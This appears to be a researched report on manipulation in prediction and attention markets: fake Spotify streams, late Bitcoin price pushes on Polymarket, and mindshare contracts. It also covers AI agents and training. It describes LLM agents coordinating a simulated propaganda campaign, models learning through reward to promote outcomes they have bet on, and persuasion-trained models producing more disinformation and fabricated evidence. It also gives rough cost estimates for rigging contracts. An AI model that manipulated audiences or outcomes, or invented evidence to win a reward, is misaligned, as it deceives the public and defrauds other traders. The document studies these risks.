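People decided much of what the AI agents on Moltbook did, so Moltbook doesn't show that agents left to themselves will pursue money. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that an agent's behaviour there depends on configuration files, written by a person, that describe its beliefs and personality and set rules for when and how it posts. An agent that follows an operator's instructions to claim CLAW every half hour behaves just like a simple scheduled script, and its posts show only what the operator wanted.

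People can post through agent accounts, so some of the posts may not have come from agents. Ayan could not tell which accounts were autonomous, which followed a person's directions and which a person operated directly. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in a single minute. Zhang and colleagues found that activity rose during business hours in North America and Europe. They take this as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively, since software can run at any hour.

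Instructions do not determine everything an agent does, however. 10a Labs points out that agents keep responding to one another after their operators have set them up, which can produce results that no single person controls. An agent told to "be active in the community" might start repeating other agents' praise for a token, even if its operator had never heard of the token. To learn whether this happens, researchers would need to see the agents' instructions as well as their posts. Moltbook does not publish the instructions, but researchers can see both in a simulation.

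### A simulated campaign

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents can organise a campaign when people give them only a goal. The team, based largely at the University of Southern California, built a small imitation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten accounts were campaigners, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

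The simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the accounts saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts they followed and half from random others. They could then write a post, comment, reshare, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers compared three sets of conditions for the campaigners and ran each three times:

- **Goal only.** Each campaigner knew the goal but not which other accounts shared it.
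- **Named teammates.** The instructions also listed the other nine campaigners.
- **Strategy meetings.** Every five rounds, the campaigners also reviewed how their posts had performed and proposed ideas. A separate agent ranked the most common ideas and sent the top five back to the group.

| Measure | Goal only | Named teammates | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reshares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
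| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 is the maximum) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaigners reshared (1 is the maximum) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts by all accounts that used the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average size of the chain of posts that a campaign post started | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise how much the agents gained just from knowing who their teammates were. On several measures, they came close to the level they reached with regular meetings. In those meetings, the agents arrived at tactics human campaigns already use, such as boosting posts that were doing well and keeping the message consistent. The agents often explained resharing a post by saying that a teammate had written it or that it was already popular. These explanations fit the results, though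 the reason a model gives for an action may not be what caused it.

A common goal was enough to produce most of the mutual promotion, which may be more striking than the differences between columns. In the first column, 82% of campaigners' reshares went to other campaigners, even though they did not know who the others were. If they had chosen accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%. They could presumably recognise one another's posts by the hashtag and the message.

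It is also somewhat unclear what the second condition tested. According to the main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to the appendix, the instructions that named the teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, part of the increase may have come from telling the agents to cooperate, not just from telling them who was on the team.

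The campaigners' posts scored 0.89 or more for similarity, much higher than the ordinary users' 0.62 or so. But the campaigners had the same assignment and nearly the same instructions, while the ordinary users had 40 different profiles. Any group of accounts run by one model with one set of instructions would probably write similar posts, whether or not they were paying attention to each other.

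The effect on the audience was modest. When the campaigners were better organised, ordinary users reshared campaign posts more often, but the audience did not become more varied. Users also did not comment more, leaving about one comment for every three posts. More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing about ten or fewer campaign posts containing it, while opponents needed to see considerably more. The increase in hashtag use across the three conditions could be chance, because there were only three goal-only runs and their results varied widely.

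All of these "users" were also copies of Llama, so the experiment measured how a language model reacts to a campaign by the same language model. Real people might be harder to persuade, or might scroll past. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. This addresses the concern that 50 accounts were too few, but doesn't show how real people would react. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stressed that the work was only a simulation but argued that such campaigns are already technically possible.

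If the owner of the forty accounts in the song example ran them by hand, they would have to decide what each one posts and which posts the others should boost. In the simulation, the researchers supplied a goal and the agents worked out the rest, so a push run by agents would take less work. But forty accounts that mostly reshare one another form an obvious cluster for anyone who maps their connections.

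### An agent with something to gain

The simulated campaigners had no money at stake and promoted the candidate because they were instructed to. None of the other cases here shows an AI agent that took a financial position and then, without prompting, created the attention that made that position profitable. Truth Terminal comes closest, since it promoted a token and held a lot of it. But traders told it about the token, it apparently received its holdings for promoting it, and Ayrey could have stopped the posts.

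Proving such a case would require trading records showing that the agent took its position before it started the promotion. It would also require the agent's full instructions, to confirm that nobody had asked for promotion, even indirectly. An instruction to "build interest in our investments" would be an indirect request for promotion, while "make this portfolio grow" would leave the method to the agent.

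Even then, the position might not have caused the posts. Truth Terminal often posted about its invented religion, so it would probably have posted many things that helped GOAT even if it had owned none. An agent that writes about music all day will sometimes praise a song it has bet on. The most direct test would be to run the same agent many times with the same instructions, give it contracts on a randomly chosen song in each run, and see whether it promotes that song more than the others.

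## Manipulation in markets that settle on streams, mentions and prices

Prediction markets keep better records than social networks. Exchanges publish prices and settlement rules, and Polymarket's trades are also on a public blockchain, so researchers can check what happened just before a contract paid out. The best evidence of manipulation comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. There is also one strong suspected case involving contracts on popularity, and some of these contracts have rules that would make cheating easy.

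### Contracts on mindshare

Polymarket and Kaito's attention markets pay according to two Kaito scores, mindshare, which measures how much of the online conversation a subject receives, and sentiment, which measures how favourable that conversation is. The data come from X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to *Polymarket Partners With Kaito to Launch Attention Markets* (Christopher). One example is a market on whether Anthropic's mindshare will be higher than OpenAI's next month. The companies planned dozens of these markets for early March 2026 and hundreds by the end of the year, starting with AI.

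Two pilot markets had opened in November 2025. One was on how high Polymarket's own mindshare would go by 31 March, and people had bet more than $1.3 million on it when the partnership was announced. Struct, which publishes data on Polymarket contracts, lists a contract on whether the score would hit 90%, with $636,000 in trading by 1,493 traders. That contract paid out if Kaito's figure reached 90% on any day between 20 November and 31 March, so a manipulator needed to succeed on only one of 132 days. A day's figure became final when Kaito released the next day's, which left little time to find fake posts.

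Anyone who discussed the bet was also talking about Polymarket, so holders of "yes" contracts could have slightly improved their chances of winning just by posting about their position.

Kaito calculates mindshare with its own models. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket and Kaito Roll Out Attention Markets for ‘Mindshare’ Trading* asks what counts towards it and who settles disputes over a figure. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* calls mindshare an AI-generated number and reports that it was so easy to manipulate that its makers changed the whole ranking system twice before betting began.

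A simplified version shows which contracts would be easiest to rig. Suppose mindshare were just a subject's share of all posts in its category. If there are T posts a day and the subject has a share s of them, the number of extra posts needed to raise its share to t is

T(t − s)/(1 − t).

With 10,000 posts a day, raising a company's share from 40% to 50% takes 2,000 extra posts, but raising it from 80% to 90% takes 10,000. Comparisons between close rivals are much easier to manipulate. If one company has 3,000 posts and the other has 3,100, then 101 extra posts change the winner. Kaito's actual score may give some accounts more weight than others. If so, a manipulator would do better to hire a few influential people than to run many new accounts.

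Kaito had previously paid for attention directly, through its Yaps programme, which rewarded people for posting. Several rival apps did the same. X ended this by revoking such apps' access to its API, the interface that outside software uses to exchange data with the site. The deal with Polymarket came about a month later, and Christopher describes it as a change of business model.

The new model could still reward people for posting, since a trader who holds the right contract gains if their posts raise the score. The money would come from other bettors instead of Kaito. X could not stop this by cutting off one company's access, because the trader can post from an ordinary account. But DeFi Rate points out that if X bans large accounts or limits access to its data, the scores could change even though public interest has not.

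### Knowing the words in advance

Other contracts settle on what somebody says. People bet hundreds of thousands of dollars on what MrBeast, YouTube's biggest creator, will say in his next video, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi reveals insider trading case against editor for MrBeast* (2026). In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had suspended one of his editors, Artem Kaptur, for two years. Kaptur had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast and had almost always won, even at long odds. According to Katten, he had to give up his profit of $5,397.58 and pay a $15,000 penalty.

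In a similar case, Gabriel Perez, who operated President Trump's teleprompter, used his early access to the speeches to bet on "mention markets", which pay if a speaker uses a particular word. The CFTC ordered him to pay about $172,000, including nearly $108,000 in profits, according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026).

These are cases of inside information rather than manipulation, because neither man is known to have changed what anybody said. Kalshi's finding against Kaptur was about what he probably knew. But an editor could cut a sentence to win a bet, or a speechwriter could add one.

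### Half a million streams of "Earrings"

In June 2026, somebody appears to have changed the outcome of a bet on Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings". The song first appeared on a 2024 mixtape. It later became popular again on TikTok, and Columbia Records released it to American pop radio in April. By late June it had spent weeks in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart without reaching first place.

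Kalshi offered a contract on the chart. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026) describes it as a bet on the most-streamed song in June, but Garbage Day gives the title as "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" The second version fits the events better, because it requires a song to lead for only one day. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation* likewise says traders were betting on whether "Earrings" would reach first place by the end of June. They put the chance at about 2.5% in the week before it did.

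On Monday 29 June, the song's US streams were almost 70% higher than on Sunday, and it rose from fourth place to first. On Tuesday Caleb Davies, who studies Spotify data and has made more than $1 million on prediction markets, said publicly that the jump appeared to be fraud. On Wednesday Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams and the song fell back to fourth. Kalshi had already paid out on the contract, which had attracted about $3 million in trading. The Financial Times first reported the surge, and Music Business Worldwide attributes the trading and removed-stream figures to Bloomberg.

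Davies calculated that a jump this large would happen by chance once in 77 octillion times. That calculation assumes daily changes follow a bell curve, but they don't, because a popular video or a new album can make streams leap. No such event seems to explain this jump, but Spotify's removal of the streams is much better evidence than Davies's calculation that they were fake.

The one-day rule made the scheme affordable. If 500,000 streams were about 70% of Sunday's total, the song was getting roughly 700,000 a day, or 21 million a month, and the same fake streams would have added only about 2% to a monthly total. They would have cost about 1,260 euros at the quarter of a cent per unit that the NATO centre paid for fake engagement. American streams that could get past Spotify's filters probably cost more, but the bet could have been profitable even at a much higher cost.

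The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that early buyers stood to make about 20 times their stake. This suggests they paid an average price closer to 5 cents than 2.5 cents, since a contract bought at 2.5 cents would have returned 40 times the stake. At 5 cents, $2,000 buys 40,000 contracts, which pay $40,000 if they win.

Nobody has shown publicly that a bettor ran the bots. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reports that Spotify did not confirm any link to betting and that there was no definitive evidence that Kalshi traders were responsible. Nobody has suggested that Todd or his team took part. Kalshi said it was investigating, and no trader appears to have been publicly named since.

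The circumstances are consistent with a bettor being behind the streams, which arrived two days before the end of the month and lifted a long shot just far enough to win. Davies says Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, suggested that Kalshi traders might have been copying traders on Polymarket. Davies replied that this was impossible because Polymarket's market on the chart didn't include Todd. His reply makes an innocent explanation for the betting on Kalshi harder to find, but it doesn't connect any bet to the bots.

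Kalshi may also have had some warning. InGame published an account by a trader who lost money on "Earrings" and had already written to Kalshi about suspected manipulation of the chart. The trader asked whether Kalshi would delay settlement, and DeNault answered that the company was investigating. At the time, the trader was worried about Olivia Dean or Drake finishing first, so the warning apparently concerned other songs. The account gives only the trader's side.

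Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara said in late April that trading in the company's music contracts had passed $400 million in 2026, though The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) reports her figure as $500 million over about three and a half months. Documented fraud is still rare, according to The Fader, but "Earrings" was an unusually visible case. A manipulator who helped a song that was already rising would have needed fewer streams and might not have attracted Davies's attention.

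### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin bet

Dai and colleagues had much more data because they studied a bet that restarts every five minutes. In February 2026 Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. The settlement price came from an oracle, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. For 16,073 of these windows up to 8 April, Dai and colleagues compared Polymarket's public trading record with the trades on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

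In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million worth of Bitcoin on Binance. A trader might still try to move the larger Binance market to profit on Polymarket, because Bitcoin's price usually changed by less than 0.07% in five minutes and a small push at the end could change the outcome when it was close.

The main measure is net order flow, the difference between the amounts that active buyers and sellers trade. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than before. The price also moved more in those seconds, and about a tenth of that movement reversed in the next ten. There was no such reversal before the launch. Price changes caused by real news tend to last, so the reversal suggests that some of the late trading had another purpose.

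The effect was strongest when the outcome was still uncertain. In about 6% of windows, the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The late increase in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

To find individual pushes, Dai and colleagues calculated a score for each window:

push intensity = size of net order flow in the last 10 seconds ÷ median size in the first 25 ten-second periods.

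The median window scored about 0.9. The researchers classed the top tenth, with scores of at least 16.11, as manipulated. The score doesn't use the contract's price or its result, which reduces the risk of selecting windows just because they ended surprisingly. The selected windows were otherwise quiet and were more common overnight and at weekends, when moving the price takes less money.

When the race was nearly even and a push went against the favourite, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows. The difference was larger when prices implied that one side had at least a 90% chance of winning. That side lost 34% of the time when there was a large push against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

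These comparisons cannot show what the traders intended. Large orders tend to move the price whatever their purpose, so windows with large late orders will have more upsets even if nobody is cheating. About half the pushes went against the favourite, even in lopsided races. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulators often try to overturn the result, but large orders from people who had never heard of the contract would also split about evenly. The launch date, the concentration in close races and the reversal are stronger evidence of manipulation.

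### Hedging, and the problem of picking winners

Someone might have an innocent reason to trade Bitcoin near the end of a window. A market maker on Polymarket who has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can hedge that risk by buying Bitcoin. A large enough hedge could push up the price by itself.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation. When a contract is almost certain to pay, a small movement in Bitcoin barely changes its value, so there is little to hedge. Yet pushes overturned a third of these near-certain results. The timing also looks wrong for hedging. Market makers' exposure built up steadily during a window, but cumulative net buying on Binance stayed close to zero until second 215, and the last ten seconds added about $1.7 million.

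The timing argument is weaker than the first one. When a contract's outcome is close, a market maker's exposure grows quickly near the end, because smaller and smaller movements in Bitcoin's price can decide who gets the whole dollar. This gives some hedgers good reason to trade late, and they may account for part of the increase seen in close contracts.

Identifying who profited is harder still. Polymarket's record shows the profit of each wallet (an account on the blockchain), but Binance's does not show who placed which order, so nobody has matched a push on Binance to a bet on Polymarket. Dai and colleagues instead looked for wallets that had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. They found 821 such wallets among about 243,000. Together these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million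 and market makers lost $0.6 million. In the other windows, the 821 wallets roughly broke even.

Choosing wallets by their profits exaggerates how much manipulators earned. If someone picked a tenth of the windows at random and listed the wallets that made at least $2,000 in them, those wallets would by construction have gained a lot in those windows, and they might well have broken even elsewhere. Some of the 821 wallets probably belonged to traders who were just lucky, or who unknowingly bet on the same side as the manipulator. A better test would choose the wallets from half of the manipulated windows and measure their profits in the other half.

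The trading patterns are good evidence that traders pushed the price, but the $8.2 million is a rough estimate of their gains. The records don't show whether any of the wallets belonged to an AI agent, since a simple program can also place an order ten seconds before a deadline.

### What happened when Polymarket used an average

Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of the price. Polymarket announced a change on 30 July, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. From 14 August the five-minute contract used the average price over the last 60 seconds, both for the starting price and for the final one. If a push raises the price by d for the last u seconds of an average that covers T seconds, the settlement price rises by only

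d × u/T.

A ten-second push therefore has a sixth of its former effect. To get the full effect, the manipulator would have to hold the price up for a whole minute while other people sold.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Late order flow fell from 30% to 13% above its old level and was no longer concentrated in close races. Late price movements also stopped reversing. The table gives the underdog's chance of winning in the original study period and under the new rule.

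| Price of the favourite | Single reading, normal window | Single reading, push against favourite | 60-second average, normal window | 60-second average, push against favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

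The researchers read the favourite's price ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one, so the two halves of the table are not exactly comparable. Even so, late pushes clearly stopped helping the underdog, and there was little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute.

Profits fell as well. Dai and colleagues identified 921 profitable wallets in the 79 days before the change, and their profits in manipulated windows fell from $7.4 million in that period to $8,000 in the 79 days afterwards. Part of this fall would have happened anyway, since traders who profit by luck rarely keep doing so, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. The publicity may also have driven some manipulators away. But the change in the table doesn't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

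Dai and colleagues also recommend longer contracts, which are harder to manipulate. In their model, each trade moves the price up or down a step, and a manipulator's final push can change the result only if those moves have almost cancelled out. If a fifth of the traders know Bitcoin's true value, the moves cancel out 48% of the time after two rounds of trading, 12% after 20 rounds and 1% after 100.

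Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract only partly fits this prediction. Late order flow rose by about 7% when the contract settled, with no reversal. In the model, a manipulator who finds a close race pushes just as readily in a long contract as in a short one, but even the close races in the fifteen-minute contract showed at most a modest increase. The comparison also used data from before the five-minute contract opened, when fewer people may have thought of this kind of manipulation. The evidence for averaging is stronger because it comes from a change to the same contract.

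### From prices to play counts

Like bets on popularity, the Bitcoin contract is vulnerable to manipulation because it has close races and precise deadlines. Both kinds of bet can be much smaller than the activity they depend on, but a manipulator only has to move a song past the one in first place on the daily chart, or the Bitcoin price past its starting point.

A false price fades faster than a false stream count, however. When somebody pushes up the price of Bitcoin, other traders can profit by selling, and the price starts to fall within seconds. Nobody can profit in the same way by correcting a stream count, so fake streams stay in it until the platform removes them.

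Averaging gives little protection against manipulation when a popularity contract settles on a running total. Suppose a contract settles on a video's total views, averaged over hourly readings on the final day. Someone who buys 50,000 fake views the day before raises every reading, and therefore the average, by 50,000. Averaging works better for measures calculated afresh each day, such as chart positions or mindshare, because a one-day burst would count for only a seventh of a weekly average.

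Delaying settlement can help with streams, because the platform may revise the figure. Spotify corrected the chart for 29 June by 1 July, so a contract that settled a few days later on the revised chart would have paid different people. A delay would not have helped with Bitcoin if the contract still used the original reading, because the distorted price was the actual price at that moment.

### Why false prices fade and false results don't

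Before these cases, research on prediction markets was fairly reassuring about manipulation. Dai and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rhode and Strumpf, who found that documented attempts to manipulate real markets affected prices only briefly. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter described in 2006, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate.

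In a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Suppose a song has a 10% chance of topping the chart, and a manipulator buys contracts that pay $1 if it does until the price reaches 25 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 25 cents and gain 15 cents per contract on average. The prospect of profiting at the manipulator's expense encourages people to study the song, and their trades make the price more accurate.

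In a field experiment for *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and tracked the prices. The effects weakened but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, more trading, or outside forecasts on the same question. Traders might correct prices faster if real money were at stake, but a small market on an obscure subject could stay wrong for a long time.

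A trader who manipulates a price may not need the change to last to profit from it. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) concerns George Santos, who traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi found that he made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price of contracts he intended to buy. He made $17,839.57. Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit. Santos could also have decided the outcome by choosing whether to attend.

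The reassuring studies rely on somebody being able to profit from the correct answer, which stops working when the manipulator changes that answer. Suppose the song has a 10% chance and a price of 25 cents, but the buyer has enough fake streams to raise the chance to 60%. A trader who sells at 25 cents then loses 35 cents per contract on average. Traders who understand the song's real audience better will be more confident in this losing bet.

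If other traders allow for fake streams, the price becomes a better forecast of the published chart but a worse measure of what people are listening to. This loss does not appear in the market's accuracy record, which compares prices only with the published chart.

The Bitcoin study covers both kinds of manipulation. On Binance, the false price began to fade within ten seconds, much as earlier research would suggest. But the Polymarket contract had already settled, so the people who lost could not recover their money when the price corrected. In the "Earrings" case, Spotify restored the chart after a trader reportedly alerted it to the suspicious streams, but Kalshi had already paid the winners.

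## What models learn when attention or accuracy is the reward

Whoever was behind the fake streams of "Earrings" presumably planned them, but a trained model could end up doing the same thing without a plan. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before getting a high score, whether it earned that score by predicting the chart or by changing it.

### How the loop works

Suppose a developer trains an agent that trades song contracts and also runs a music account. In each round, the agent makes many practice runs. The developer keeps the runs in which the agent's contracts paid out and trains the next version to imitate them. In 1% of the first runs, the agent happens to post about the song it has bet on. Songs win 10% of the time without such posts and 12% with them.

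Promotion is then slightly more common among the winning runs, at about 1.2%, so the next version promotes slightly more often. If this continues, after k rounds

odds of promotion = starting odds × (12/10)ᵏ.

At first the agent promotes its own song in 1% of its runs. This rises to more than half after 26 rounds and about 99% after 50. These figures are invented, but an agent can learn to promote its song this way without being told to and without understanding why promotion is rewarded.

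Chance can stop the process early. If the first round has 1,000 runs, only about ten include promotion, and there is a 28% chance that none of those ten wins. The next version would then have no example of promotion to copy. A language model that has read a lot of marketing would probably use promotion in well over 1% of its first runs, which makes this less likely.

### Finding the incentive on a diagram

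Developers can look for such opportunities before they train anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a system recommends posts and is scored by the number of clicks. The choice of post affects clicks directly, because users click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing their opinions.

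The system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions if it can raise its score by influencing them. This requires a chain of arrows from the choice of post to the user's opinions and from there to clicks. To isolate this effect, they ask how likely the user would be to click on an ordinary post if a different post had already changed their opinions. If that likelihood is higher than usual, changing opinions raises the system's score separately from any direct effect of the post on clicks.

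In the song example, the diagram has an arrow from the agent's posts to the stream count and another from the stream count to the payout. The diagram for a trader that cannot post lacks the first arrow. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) suggests using such diagrams to find the points of influence that need extra protection, which here would be the stream count. A diagram shows only that influencing the count would be profitable, and whether a model learns to do so depends on the training method.

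### Incentives that training can hide or expose

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would raise the score but the training method would not learn it, however long it ran. Developers may unknowingly rely on the method not learning the behaviour, and a routine change of method could lead the system to learn it. One harm the paper mentions is a system that drives up the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting a rise.

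The first test is a small prediction task. In each round the model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average penalty on the second number and removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next round. This lowers the average total penalty whenever the variance of the first number is above 0.25.

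Models almost never learned this trick through ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction towards the number that just appeared. The second number averages zero whatever the model predicted before. The researchers then added population-based training, in which several copies of a model train side by side, and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to predict above 0.5 could score better overall, so they spread. With large populations, the models often made the false prediction, although the scoring formula had not changed.

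In the second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so always cooperating scores better in the long run. The researchers set the training to count only the current round, which should have made the agent defect. Agents trained the ordinary way did defect, but large populations of agents often learned to cooperate.

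Even without any population, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that rarely changes its move mostly sees what happens when it cooperates twice in a row or defects twice in a row, and cooperation looks better in that comparison. Setting the training to ignore future rewards therefore isn't enough to rule out steering.

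Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. The researchers scored the model on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made the model accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. When models of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more of this drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. A weak model could therefore pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result does not show how easily real readers change.

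The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among separate environments, so that the benefit of one copy's influence went to the next copy in that environment. This worked well in the two small tests, with a few exceptions, but not on the simulated news site.

### What the loop needs

For training to turn a forecaster into a promoter, the agent needs a way to influence the outcome, such as a social media account, a widely read forecast or enough money to move a price. Feedback from the changed outcome must then reach the model's parameters or notes that it reads before its next decision. The time horizon must also be long enough to connect the action with its result.

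Suppose the agent posts on Wednesday about a contract that settles on Friday, and the developer scores each action by the value of the agent's trading account an hour later. The post gets no credit for Friday's payout. But if other traders see the post and the contract's price rises within the hour, the account gains value and the post scores higher. A market price can therefore let the agent learn from its posts with a shorter reward horizon, and so can the price of a token.

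A capable model might also promote its holdings without ever having been rewarded for promotion. If it is told to make a portfolio grow, it may work out from general knowledge that publicity would help. It would still need a channel for that publicity.

### Systems that only predict

It is harder to say whether these conditions apply to a system that only predicts. A common example is the imaginary machine in Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019). The concern is that predictions that help bring themselves about will be right more often, so selecting for accuracy could favour them even if nobody wants the machine to have influence.

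A developer might object that many predictors learn from fixed records. Suppose a model learns from ten years of music charts. Every song in the records has already succeeded or failed, so no prediction during training can change a result, and the model's errors give it no feedback about influence. If the developer then stops training and publishes the model's forecasts, the model is never rewarded for influencing which songs succeed.

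This is a good objection about the original training. But developers often retrain models on newer data, which may include outcomes that the old forecasts influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle. If the developer also keeps whichever version has the best live record, that selection again pulls models towards extreme fixed points.

A predictor could also reach a self-fulfilling forecast without being rewarded for influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a sequel to John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), supposes that the machine has learned of some system whose predictions always seem to come true. The machine keeps revising its forecast to match what would happen if that system announced it, until it reaches a fixed point. It can do this without recognising that system as itself, so keeping it unaware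 of itself would not prevent the outcome. The argument depends on a particular way of forecasting and on the machine having learned that such systems exist.

A deployed trading agent with social media accounts is a much clearer case. It can try to attract attention by posting, and every settled contract gives it feedback. If it keeps notes, it can connect a profit on Friday with its posts on Wednesday, even if the developer never updates its parameters. A note such as "posting before the deadline helped" would be enough for it to apply the lesson to its next trade.

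### Training models to win an audience

Researchers have trained language models on audience response, though without giving them anything to bet on. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

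GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose a message. In the simpler of two training methods, the model being trained learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had produced it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

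After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points more than an even split. The paper measures engagement by these choices between two posts rather than by views or shares. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after this training.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
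|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

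The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, a bigger increase than chance would normally produce. Llama, a model of the same size on the same task, also wrote more popular posts, which won 52.4% of the time, but their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. So a model can win a larger audience without making more false claims.

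Some of the flagged errors are also small. In the paper's example of disinformation, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. A news agency would correct this error, but it looks more like careless rounding than a tactic for gaining attention.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The gains in popularity were similar or larger. Disinformation in social media posts rose by an average of only 9.2% relative to the starting rate, compared with 71.1% for the first audience, and in campaign statements it did not rise on average. Populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, so those results are more robust.

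Before training, Qwen's rate of disinformation was 1.66% in one set of runs and 2.70% in the other, although an untrained model's posts should not depend on who will read them. Some of the changes in the table may therefore be variation between batches of posts. The paper's error margins come from repeating the GPT-4o check, so they would not include this variation.

In the only test on people, participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost the same share as in the simulation. Nobody tested whether people preferred the trained models' social media posts, or whether they would have noticed the false claims.

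### Stronger training and invented evidence

A later experiment trained models harder on a similar reward and found a larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any evidence not on the list as fabricated. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the score depended only on how far the model moved a simulated juror towards conviction.

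The larger model initially raised a sceptical juror's belief in conviction by an average of 37 points, from a starting level of 10%. After 100 training steps, it raised that belief by 86 points. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

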